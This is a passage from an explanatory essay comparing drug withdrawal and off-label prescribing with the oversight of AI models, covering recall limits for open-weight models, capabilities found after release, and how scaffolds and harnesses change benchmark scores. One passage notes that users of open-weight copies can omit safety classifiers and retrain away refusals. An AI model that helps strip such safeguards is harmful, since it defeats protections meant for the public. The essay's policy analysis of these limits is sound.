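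The Commission's AI Office may talk to the developer before making such a request, and if the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer and give the developer a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount.

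This is much closer to drug law than Lutnick's letter was, since the developer knows in advance which powers the Commission has and can go to court. But "necessary and appropriate" is no clearer a threshold for withdrawal than Health Canada's scientific judgment. The Commission is also in a weaker position than it is with medicines. It never approved the model, so it has no approval to suspend and usually has less evidence about the product than a drug regulator would.

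### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Anthropic and OpenAI could act within hours because users never had a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own download page, but it has no list of everyone who has the files and cannot delete their copies. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other people had copies, and one was soon available there.

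The AI Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the Commission ordered a developer to recall an open-weight model, the developer could not comply. It could stop official downloads, which the act calls withdrawal, and ask sharing sites to remove copies. It could also end the license, which would affect companies with lawyers much more than criminals.

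Restrictions fail when the developer doesn't control users' copies of a model. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 and every user had it the next day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a new classifier, but users have to install it, and anyone who wants the dangerous ability will leave it out. They can also retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals. Even a badly managed drug withdrawal eventually works, because tablets run out or expire and patients need new ones from the manufacturer, but a model file doesn't wear out and can be copied easily.

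Open-weight models also limit what a government gains by shutting down a hosted one. Anthropic lists Kimi K2.7 among the weaker models that matched Fable 5's results in Amazon's report. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, routinely publishes the weights of its Kimi models. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have kept using Kimi throughout the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable.

Supporters of open weights see an advantage in the same facts. A hospital or software company that runs its own copy of a model keeps it even if the developer goes out of business or a government orders the developer to cut off foreigners, a protection that Fable 5's customers abroad did not have.

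## Off-label use and the discovery of new uses for drugs

When regulators restrict or withdraw a drug, they act against the company that sells it and seldom tell doctors what to prescribe. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug off-label, and by most estimates at least a fifth of their prescriptions are off-label. Some standard treatments began as off-label uses, and so did the diet-drug combination fen-phen, which damaged the heart valves of many people who took it.

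### The company's claims and the doctor's judgment

The FDA approves a drug only for specific uses, but it generally doesn't regulate how doctors use the drug afterward. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the history of this arrangement in *United States v. Caronia* (2012). The Supreme Court has called off-label use an accepted and necessary result of regulating medical products without interfering in medicine, and the FDA told doctors in 1982 that such uses could be "appropriate and rational". American law does prohibit the off-label use of some drugs, such as human growth hormone.

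Doctors are responsible for off-label prescriptions just as they are for any other treatment. A patient who is harmed can sue for malpractice, and the court asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, which is what competent doctors would do in the same situation. Some off-label treatments are the standard of care, so in theory a doctor could also be at fault for withholding one. Such claims are very rare. *Off-Label Notes* (Bexis, 2026), a lawyer's column, describes a Maryland lawsuit, won by the hospital, over its failure to use a drug that the FDA had not yet approved for anything, and mentions only one earlier case.

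The rules for companies depend on a drug's intended use. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bans the sale of "misbranded" drugs but doesn't expressly ban off-label promotion. A drug is misbranded if its label lacks adequate directions for the uses the seller intends, and a company's statements are evidence of what it intends. If a sales representative tells doctors that an epilepsy drug treats migraine, migraine becomes an intended use, the label has no directions for it, and selling the drug becomes a crime. Prosecutors went further and treated the promotion itself as the crime.

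### Neurontin, Xyrem and the limits on promotion

The FDA approved gabapentin (Neurontin) in December 1993 for epilepsy patients who were already taking another drug. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, promoted it for bipolar disorder, pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder and several other conditions, according to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million to Resolve Criminal & Civil Health Care* (2004). The company also promoted it as a sole treatment for epilepsy, a use the FDA had specifically rejected. Warner-Lambert kept recommending the drug for bipolar disorder after a study found that a placebo worked as well or better.

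Warner-Lambert paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings", some of them in Hawaii or at the 1996 Olympics, where speakers recommended off-label uses. It paid other doctors to let a sales representative sit in on appointments and suggest treatments. When a speaker at a supposedly independent event planned to make unfavorable remarks, the company planted people in the audience to ask helpful questions. David Franklin, a former employee, sued on the government's behalf under a law that rewards whistleblowers. In May 2004 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $430 million, including a $240 million criminal fine.

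Sales of Neurontin to the Department of Veterans Affairs grew from $287,000 in 1994 to $43.2 million in 2002. Prosecutors attributed only part of the growth in off-label sales to the illegal marketing. Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, accepted a compliance program as part of the settlement. Five years later it agreed to pay $2.3 billion over the illegal promotion of other products, including the painkiller Bextra, according to the Department of Justice.

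In 2012 the Second Circuit made it harder to prosecute people for promoting off-label uses. Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a strong sedative that the FDA had approved for narcolepsy. In October 2005 a doctor working with investigators recorded him recommending it for fibromyalgia and other unapproved uses. A jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug.

The court overturned the conviction by two votes to one. The majority pointed out that off-label prescribing is legal and that professors and doctors may recommend it freely, so the government was punishing only manufacturers for saying the same things. Under the First Amendment, a limit on truthful commercial speech must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. The majority held that the restriction on manufacturers failed both tests. It reasoned that doctors could still prescribe off-label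 under the restriction, but with less information, and that the government had other options, such as capping off-label prescriptions or banning the most dangerous uses.

Judge Debra Ann Livingston dissented, arguing that Caronia's words were simply evidence of how the company intended people to use Xyrem, and that the First Amendment has never prevented prosecutors from using speech to prove intent. She gave the example of a hardware store, which may sell turpentine but may not label it as a cure for every pain. She feared that the majority's reasoning would undermine drug regulation as a whole.

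The ruling protects only truthful promotion of a lawful use, so Warner-Lambert's false claims would still be illegal. The government had not argued that Caronia's statements were false, although he had called Xyrem very safe and its label had a boxed warning. The ruling is binding precedent only for federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

In January 2025, the FDA issued guidance for companies that send doctors journal reprints, clinical guidelines and reference texts about unapproved uses (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information*, 2025). If a company follows the recommendations, the agency doesn't intend to treat the communication by itself as evidence of a new intended use (RAPS, *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*, 2025). The guidance was not yet in force when it was published, because the White House budget office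 still had to approve part of it (Mondaq, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Unapproved Uses*, 2025).

A 2023 draft of the FDA's guidance told companies not to use persuasive marketing techniques in communications about off-label uses. The final version instead distinguishes between trying to convince a doctor to prescribe the product and giving the doctor information to evaluate, according to the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Off-Label Drug Guidance*. This distinction will be hard to enforce because a well-chosen journal article can both inform and persuade.

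The European Union likewise forbids companies to advertise a medicine in ways that conflict with its approved product information, and leaves each country to regulate its own doctors. Some countries go further than the United States in organizing off-label use. France's medicines agency can set out a temporary framework for a particular use and require doctors to collect data on the patients. Italy has a list of off-label uses that its health service will pay for. The list included injecting the cancer drug bevacizumab into the eye to treat a common cause of blindness, which costs much less than using the drug approved for that purpose. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that EU law did not prevent Italy from paying for this use.

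### How common off-label use is and how much evidence supports it

In 2001, doctors in the United States wrote about 725 million prescriptions for 160 commonly used drugs, and about 150 million of them (21 percent) were off-label, according to *Off-label prescribing among office-based physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006). The estimate is based on a survey in which 3,500 doctors recorded their patients' diagnoses and treatments. The paper classified 73 percent of the off-label prescriptions as having little or no scientific support because a standard drug reference did not rate the evidence for those uses as at least good.

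Gabapentin had the highest off-label share of any single drug, at 83 percent. Doctors commonly prescribed it for bipolar disorder and chronic pain without adequate evidence, according to Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006). Warner-Lambert had promoted it for both uses.

More recent figures depend heavily on the definition of off-label use. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) analyzed 1.6 million American prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. Under a broad test, which treats a prescription as on-label if the patient has any condition named on the drug's label, 25 percent were off-label. Under a narrow test, which considers only the condition linked to that prescription, the share was about 44 percent. For example, if a patient with epilepsy takes gabapentin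 for back pain, the prescription is on-label under the broad test because the patient has epilepsy, but off-label under the narrow one. The narrow test fits the legal meaning better, but it can misclassify prescriptions when a household reports a condition vaguely.

| Study | Prescriptions | Share off-label |
|---|---|---|
| Radley and colleagues | 160 common drugs, US, 2001 | 21% |
| Bradford and colleagues, as cited by Blankart and Lichtenberg | US office visits, 1993 and 2008 | 29.9% and 38.3% |
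| Eguale and colleagues | Quebec clinics, 2005–2009 | 11% |
| Blankart and Lichtenberg | US households, 2016–2021 | 25% or 44% |

Off-label use is more common among children, whom companies often leave out of trials. *Analysis of off-label drug use and its influencing factors in pediatric patients* cites a 2024 study in which 46 percent of hospitalized children worldwide received an off-label prescription. The figure was 42 percent in Europe and 38 percent in North America.

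Blankart and Lichtenberg also report that 54 percent of all prescriptions were contraindicated because of a condition the patient had. The share was lower for off-label prescriptions (48.8 percent) than for on-label ones (56.2 percent). These figures are probably too high because the analysis grouped diseases into broad categories, so a warning about one disease could be counted for patients who had only a milder, related one.

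### Whether off-label use does more harm

The best evidence comes from Quebec, where one group of clinics used software that required doctors to enter the reason for every new prescription. Doctors also had to record why they stopped a drug or changed its dose, and the nature of any adverse event. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009.

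One study found 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 person-months of on-label use and 19.7 per 10,000 of off-label use. (A person-month is one patient taking a drug for one month.) Among off-label uses without strong scientific evidence, the rate was 21.7, which is one more event than with on-label use for every 1,087 months of treatment, or about 91 years.

Eguale and colleagues calculated a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of adverse events in off-label use with the rate in on-label use. They adjusted it for patient characteristics such as age, other illnesses and the number of drugs taken.

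| Kind of use | Adjusted hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 1 | Reference group |
| All off-label | 1.44 | 1.30–1.60 |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 1.54 | 1.37–1.72 |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 1.10 | 0.88–1.38 |

Eguale and colleagues conclude that off-label use with strong evidence was as safe as on-label use. That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because the confidence interval also allows for an increase in adverse drug events of up to 38 percent. The finding about poorly supported uses matters more in practice, because about four in five off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence (Syrop, 2015, *Association Between Off-Label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in Adults*).

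It is harder to say how much of the extra harm comes from the drugs. Tobias Dreischulte, a pharmacist quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* (2015), argued that off-label patients are likely to be more vulnerable to begin with. That may be why companies left them out of trials. The adjustment may not have fully removed this difference.

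Many patients who receive drugs off-label have also run out of approved options. *Outcomes of off-label drug uses in hospitals* followed 226 patients in five hospitals who had already tried a median of three other treatments. The evidence for the off-label drug was weak in about half the cases. Seventy-one patients had a complete response and 82 a partial one, while 58 had adverse effects, 11 of them severe. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many patients would have improved anyway, but the results help explain why doctors are willing to try off-label drugs.

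### Doctors who find new uses

Practicing doctors discover many new uses for drugs, much as users of AI models find uses that developers did not plan. Researchers took 29 new drugs that the FDA approved in 1998, searched the next five years of medical literature, and found 143 new uses. They traced each use to its first published report and asked the authors how the idea had arisen. Clinicians had found 82 of the uses (57 percent) in their own practice, independently of research at drug companies and universities. The 143 include all published uses, whether or not later trials confirmed them, and the share credited to clinicians relies partly on the authors' accounts.

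Thalidomide, whose harms led to modern reporting systems, also became a treatment through doctors' observations. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it as a sedative to a leprosy patient who was in too much pain to sleep. The patient had erythema nodosum leprosum, a complication that causes fever and painful skin lumps, and these symptoms cleared within days. Sheskin tried the drug on other patients with similar results, and controlled trials later confirmed the effect. The FDA approved thalidomide for this complication in 1998.

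Few Americans have leprosy, but thalidomide's approval let doctors prescribe it for other diseases. Laboratory work had shown that the drug slows the growth of new blood vessels, which tumors need. Doctors at the University of Arkansas tried it on patients with advanced multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and reported in 1999 that 32 percent of 84 patients had responded. The FDA did not approve thalidomide for newly diagnosed myeloma until 2006, so for years most American patients who took it took it off-label. Its maker, Celgene, agreed in 2017 to pay $280 million to settle claims that it had promoted thalidomide and a related drug for unapproved cancer uses.

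### Fen-phen

Fen-phen combined two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine. The FDA had approved phentermine in 1959 and fenfluramine in 1973, each for short-term use, but never the combination. Michael Weintraub, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, reasoned that the two drugs act on different chemicals in the brain, so lower doses of both might work with fewer side effects. In his trial of 121 overweight people, those on the combination had lost an average of 14.2 kilograms after 34 weeks, compared with 4.6 kilograms on placebo.

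After Weintraub published his results in 1992, doctors and commercial weight-loss clinics began to prescribe fenfluramine and phentermine together, often for much longer than the labels recommended. In 1996 American doctors wrote more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs. That year the FDA also approved dexfenfluramine (Redux), a close relative of fenfluramine.

Doctors already knew that fenfluramine and similar drugs can cause pulmonary hypertension, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. A 1996 European study found that people who had taken appetite suppressants for more than three months had about 23 times the usual odds of the disease. But the disease is so rare that many doctors thought obesity was the greater danger.

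Clinicians in Fargo, North Dakota, noticed a different harm, leaking heart valves. Pam Ruff, a technician who performed heart ultrasounds, saw the leaks in women who were unusually young for the problem and found that the women had taken fen-phen. Jack Crary, a cardiologist there, discussed the cases with Heidi Connolly at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, who had seen a similar one. They and their colleagues collected 24 cases, all in women. The patients' average age was 44, and they had taken the drugs for about a year on average. Five had needed heart surgery.

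Leaking heart valves are common in older people, so the diagnosis alone would not have suggested a drug as the cause. But these valves had a glistening white layer, like the damage doctors see in patients with carcinoid tumors, which release large amounts of the chemical messenger serotonin. Fenfluramine also raises serotonin levels.

The Mayo Clinic announced the findings on July 8, 1997, and the FDA alerted doctors the same day. The agency then gathered ultrasound results from several clinics for patients who had been taking the drugs and had no symptoms, and about 30 percent of them had abnormal heart valves. On September 15 the makers withdrew fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine at the FDA's request. Phentermine stayed on the market. American Home Products, which had sold both withdrawn drugs, agreed two years later to a settlement of about $3.75 billion.

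The 30 percent figure overstated the drugs' effect because the clinics had no untreated group for comparison. In a later study with such a group, 13.7 percent of fen-phen users had a leaking aortic valve, compared with 4.1 percent of untreated people, which is still a difference of nearly 10 percentage points.

Weintraub's trial could have missed valve damage even if it was common, because mild valve leaks cause no symptoms and nobody routinely scanned the participants' hearts. If about 60 participants took the combination and the drugs damaged the valves of 1 in 10, there would have been about six cases. Without scans, a trial of 10,000 people could have missed the problem too.

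Fenfluramine itself, rather than its combination with phentermine, probably caused the valve damage. Dexfenfluramine also damaged valves when patients took it alone, and researchers later found that a breakdown product of fenfluramine stimulates a serotonin receptor on valve cells, which makes the cells multiply. Fenfluramine had been sold in the United States for 24 years by 1997. Off-label use exposed many more people to it for longer, which made the harm easier to notice.

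Fenfluramine returned to the market in 2020, when the FDA approved low doses of it for a new use, treating seizures in people with Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy that begins in infancy. The label has a boxed warning about heart valve disease and pulmonary hypertension, and the FDA required regular heart ultrasounds for patients.

### How a new use reaches the label

To add a use to a label, a company files a supplemental application with the FDA. The new use must meet the same legal standard of evidence as the original one, though the FDA can accept a single well-controlled study if other evidence confirms the result. The company can draw on what it already knows about the drug's safety but usually needs new trials to show that the drug works for the new disease.

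Companies often have little reason to pay for the trials needed to add a new use to a drug's label, because doctors can already prescribe the drug for that use. The incentive nearly disappears once cheap generic versions are on sale. Bexis gives the example of methotrexate, which doctors have used for more than 20 years to treat juvenile dermatomyositis, an autoimmune disease that affects about 3 in 1 million children. The label still doesn't mention this use because generic manufacturers aren't set up to run the necessary trials.

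A company can also benefit from keeping a use off the label. Warner-Lambert chose not to seek approval for gabapentin's new uses because the drug's patent was close to expiring. The company feared that generic versions approved for those uses would compete with a successor drug it was developing.

The FDA has sometimes initiated label changes itself. For leucovorin, a form of folic acid, it worked with the manufacturer to add treatment of a rare genetic disorder to the label, relying on published case reports and knowledge of how the drug works instead of a new trial. Through Project Renewal, it has updated the labels of three older cancer drugs. A provision of the 2020 budget legislation also lets the agency require label changes for some generic drugs if the original has left the market for reasons other than safety or effectiveness.

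In May 2026 the FDA asked the public which other drugs it should handle this way. Its request focuses on approved drugs for which no company seems interested in adding a use (Federal Register, 2026). A strong candidate should have compelling evidence that it works for the new use, the same dosage form and route of administration as an approved use (for example, a tablet for both), and comparable safety in the new patients. The FDA's initial priorities include metabolic and neurodegenerative diseases, conditions related to menopause, testosterone deficiency, substance use disorders and rare diseases.

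The agency also wants to hear about candidates with weaker evidence, and it sorts all of them into three groups:

- drugs whose existing studies may already be enough for approval
- drugs with promising case reports or small pilot studies, which need larger trials
- drugs with only laboratory or computer-based evidence, including predictions from AI, and no results in patients

Only drugs in the first group could gain a new use without further research. For the others, the request doesn't specify who would pay for the trials, and funding is the main obstacle for a drug like methotrexate. The request includes questions about what is stopping companies and what the government could do about it. The FDA extended the deadline for comments to July 11 and planned a public workshop, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Extends Comment Period, Announces Public Workshop on Drug Repurposing*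 (2026).

The FDA also asks how it could collect data on off-label use. It already runs a website with the National Institutes of Health, CURE ID, where doctors post standardized reports of how patients fared on off-label treatments. FDA Law Blog's *Old Drugs, New Tricks* describes how researchers use the reports to choose drugs for further study. Doctors are probably more likely to post a success than a failure, and the site has no count of everyone who received the treatment. The Quebec clinics' software avoided both problems because doctors had to enter a reason for every new prescription, whatever happened to the patient. Eguale and colleagues recommend designing future electronic health records to collect these reasons too.

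## Capabilities and uses found in AI models after release

Jacob Sheskin discovered that thalidomide helps leprosy patients when he gave it to one who couldn't sleep. A trial of thalidomide as a sedative, however large, would not have shown this unless it had enrolled people with leprosy. Outsiders find new abilities in AI models in a similar way, by trying something the developer's testers did not. An ability that testers missed therefore has more in common with an undiscovered use of a drug than with a rare side effect.

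### Why more tests of the same kind don't help

Patients differ, so a larger drug trial is more likely to include someone who has a rare reaction. But every copy of an AI model has the same parameters, so a hidden ability is present in all of them, including the copy the testers used. The testers missed it because they didn't use the right prompt, tool or further training.

If a model fails all *n* times that testers try one kind of prompt, its chance of success with that kind of prompt is probably below 3/*n*, by the rule of three. After 30,000 failures, for example, that chance is probably below 1 in 10,000. These failures provide no information about the model's chance of success with the best prompt that anyone will ever write, which could be close to 1.

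Testers can find some failures by repeating the same request more times. A model usually varies its answers to the same request, so it may give a dangerous answer only once in 10,000 tries. Testers who ask 100 times will probably miss it, just as a small drug trial will probably miss a rare reaction.

A successful test is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because a single working demonstration proves that a model has an ability. Anyone with access to the same version can check the result.

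### Abilities found in finished models

The best-known example is step-by-step prompting. In 2022, people usually showed a model several example questions with answers before asking a new one. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also wrote out the working in each of eight examples. Without further training, the score of OpenAI's GPT-3 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, rose from 15.6 to 46.9 percent, and that of Google's PaLM rose from 17.9 to 56.9 percent.

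Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then found that they could replace the examples with the words "Let's think step by step", added to each question. They ran their GPT-3 tests through the service OpenAI already offered to customers.

| What the same GPT-3 model received | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 10.4% |
| Two examples with answers | 15.6% |
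| Eight examples with answers | 15.6% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with the working written out | 48.7% |

Going from two ordinary examples to eight made no difference. A longer test would have reduced the margin of error around 10.4 percent, from about 1.9 points with 1,000 questions to about 0.2 with 100,000, but it would not have shown testers that the model could solve four times as many problems.

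Whether a working prompt is found can also depend on who is testing the model. Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two members of the team couldn't write a prompt that worked, despite their best efforts, but a third wrote one that got the model to do the task perfectly. If only the first two had tested the model, they would have concluded that it lacked the ability.

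Step-by-step prompts sometimes lower scores, so testers couldn't have solved the problem by using them for everything. The method lowered the GSM8K scores of three smaller versions of GPT-3, in one case from 4.0 to 2.4 percent. On a set of commonsense questions, the added phrase lowered the larger model's score from 68.8 to 64.6 percent.

Users no longer need the phrase, because developers now train their models to reason before they answer. Prompting is one of several ways to get more out of a finished model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many of them by estimating how much more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement. The paper calls this the compute-equivalent gain. It equals *C*′/*C*, where *C* is the computing power used to train the model and *C*′ is the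 computing power needed to match the improved model by training alone.

In one example, researchers trained a model to check answers to math problems. The original model wrote 100 answers to each problem, and the checker chose the one it rated highest. With this help, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that had no checker. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the checker improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

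| Method | Gain in training computing power | One-time cost, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 times on some tests | About 0.1% |
| Step-by-step prompting | More than 9 times on many tests | None |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 times on a math test | About 0.05% |
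| A program that lets a model plan, remember and learn from its mistakes | More than 10 times on a programming test | None |

Giving a model more attempts can also bring out ability, if there is a way to pick the good ones. A small version of the programming system AlphaCode given a million attempts at each problem beat a version given a thousand, although the second took about 100 times as much computing power to train.

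Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and most of the gains apply only to particular kinds of task. A few of their estimates are hard to believe, as they acknowledge, including a gain of 1.2 million times on a math test. Newer models also come with several of these methods built in, so the remaining gains may be smaller. Their finding that the methods cost little is more lasting. They cite an estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Further training at 0.1 percent of that would cost about $50,000, which a university, a small company or a criminal group could afford.

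One proposal is for developers to leave a "safety buffer" by introducing strict safeguards before their tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level. This would allow for improvements that outsiders might find later. It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be, because past gains give only a rough idea and nobody can measure the gains from a method that doesn't exist yet.

### One model, two scores

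Many current tests give a model a task with several steps and let it use tools. The model works inside a scaffold, or harness, which is a program that passes the model's instructions to the tools, returns the results and controls which earlier information the model can use. A poor scaffold can keep a test from revealing an ability, just as a poor prompt can.

In late November 2025, Princeton researchers published scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Their page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42 percent with one scaffold and 33 percent with another. Within about a week, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, told them that the model did far better with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The team's *Claude Code* page now lists 78 percent, at about half the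 cost of the 42 percent run. According to Sayash Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), the team spent three days checking the result and then declared the benchmark solved. Grading mistakes had also lowered the score.

An AI company's own scaffold doesn't always work better than an outside tester's. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's usual scaffolds with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Neither did better than METR's, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. On CORE-Bench, however, Claude Code had nearly doubled the score of the same Claude model. The results probably differ because of the tasks and the quality of the testers' original scaffolds, so careful testers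 can close much of the gap. They still can't tell from their own results whether a better scaffold exists.

The largest recent differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the company kept the reasoning and summarized the old record instead of deleting it.

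When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI-3 games, tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort.

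| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, were published together and are both for Astra. The model scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

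TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The two figures came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, which is still a large improvement.

Both harnesses have reasonable uses. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare companies on equal terms, and will now publish both results. The higher figure better shows what a released model lets people do, because OpenAI uses the same two memory features in ChatGPT and Codex. A safety tester who relied on a generic harness could underestimate the capabilities ordinary customers already have.

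Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who studied the Princeton data, write that in some cases it makes nearly as much sense to ask which scaffold someone is running as which model. Just as a drug trial reports the dose, a claim that a model can't do something should report the prompts, tools and scaffold used, and the date, because a better method may appear soon afterward.

### What "off-label" could mean for a model

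No regulator has approved a general-purpose model for particular uses, so either all of its uses are off-label or the term doesn't apply. But developers publish two documents that serve some of the same purposes as a drug label. A usage policy lists prohibited uses of the model, and a system card describes the developer's pre-release tests and the risks they revealed.

| | Drug label | Usage policy | System card |
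|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what it says | Company and regulator | Developer | Developer |
| Main content | Approved uses, doses, warnings, known reactions | Forbidden uses | Test results and known risks |
| Evidence that a use works | Usually controlled trials | None | Test scores, rarely studies of users |
| What it leaves out | Uses that the regulator has not assessed, which doctors may still try | Everything the developer allows | Abilities that testers did not look for or find |

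A drug label lists the uses that a company has shown to work and leaves other uses to doctors' judgment. An AI developer's usage policy instead lists forbidden uses and lets people try anything else, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. Asking a chatbot to write malware breaks the policy, which is more like using a drug for an illegal purpose than using it off-label. A request to plan a diet for kidney disease may break no rule, though perhaps nobody has tested how well the chatbot does this.

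The nearest AI equivalent of off-label use is using a model in a permitted way without published evidence that this works for the people concerned. By that definition, much of what people do with chatbots is off-label. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare general-purpose models to a Swiss army knife and consider it impossible to specify every use in advance. They cite a study that sorted people's uses of language models into at least a hundred categories.

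Legal writers have applied the term "off-label use" mainly to AI products that have an approved use. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2024 article by a law student, covers devices that the FDA has cleared for one purpose but doctors use for another. It argues that doctors may not know enough about AI to judge such uses, and calls for binding federal rules supported by state regulation.

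*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) uses a hypothetical example to show how easily a language model can be used beyond its intended purpose. A tool reads chest X-rays to help family doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. Its developer intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms. One doctor asks it to look for signs of lung cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers. The tool is now being used for patients with other lung diseases, although its developer never assessed it for them and nobody changed the software.

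Under European device law, developers are expected to watch for off-label use after a product goes on sale and to check whether the risks are still acceptable, but the law starts from a fixed intended use. Onitiu and colleagues propose that developers instead start with the people and tasks the model could plausibly serve, and work backward to the risks. This would catch the abscess question, but it would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot, where the list of plausible tasks has no obvious end.

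General chatbots can also function as medical devices without being sold as such. Gary Weissman and colleagues tested two popular language models in 2025 and found that both readily produced decision support like that of a medical device across a range of clinical scenarios, though the FDA had authorized neither for that purpose. In the United States, whether software counts as a device depends largely on its maker's intended use, and a company that offers a chatbot for general use can say that it isn't meant for diagnosis.

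A chatbot will discuss anyone's symptoms fluently and confidently, and a patient may reasonably take its answer for medical advice, regardless of the company's terms.

### Nobody writes the prescription

Off-label prescribing is tolerable partly because a doctor oversees the patient's use of the drug. The doctor has trained for years and holds a license that a state can take away. She examines the patient, records the diagnosis and treatment, and can be sued if she falls below the standard of care. If the drug does harm, she can stop it and report what happened.

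A chatbot answers unless a safeguard stops it, and it usually has no information about the user beyond what they have typed. A question about a fatal dose of a painkiller might come from a nurse, a novelist or someone planning suicide. The developer may keep a log of the conversation, but the log seldom shows why the person asked or what they did afterward.

Doctors do not always prescribe well. They went on giving cisapride to patients who should not have taken it, and about four in five off-label prescriptions in the Quebec study lacked strong evidence. Recording why a drug was prescribed may matter as much as the doctor's judgment. The Quebec researchers could show that poorly supported uses did more harm only because doctors had entered a reason for each prescription. Chatbots have no equivalent record, so even a developer with complete logs would struggle to compare well-supported uses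 with the rest.

Drug regulators let people buy some medicines, such as mild painkillers, without a prescription. They generally want to know that buyers can recognize their own condition and use the drug safely by following the label. People can also use chatbots directly, but chatbots do not come with a limited set of uses or instructions for each one.

In some settings, a professional does stand between the model and the person affected. A lawyer who asks a model to draft a contract, or a doctor who asks it for possible diagnoses, is trained, licensed and responsible for the result. But Onitiu and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because a doctor who already suspects an abscess will tend to ask the model about an abscess. Doctors also learn in their training how drugs fail, but few have learned how language models fail.

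A company that builds a product on someone else's model is another possible intermediary. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg describe changes such a company can make, from writing better prompts to connecting the model to the company's documents to training it further. They treat the output as the joint result of the original developer's work and the company's changes. If the developer keeps a copy of the unmodified model, investigators can run a harmful request on both versions. If only the modified version gives a harmful response, the company's changes are probably the cause.

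Their proposal would make a company responsible as the provider of a new model once it had substantially changed the original. Whether a change is substantial would depend on the computing power used and on whether the change creates or increases a risk. The risk test is important because a threshold based on computing power alone would have to be very low to catch dangerous changes that use little of it. In the cases Davidson and colleagues surveyed, further training usually took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the original model.

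### Benefits and risks of open discovery

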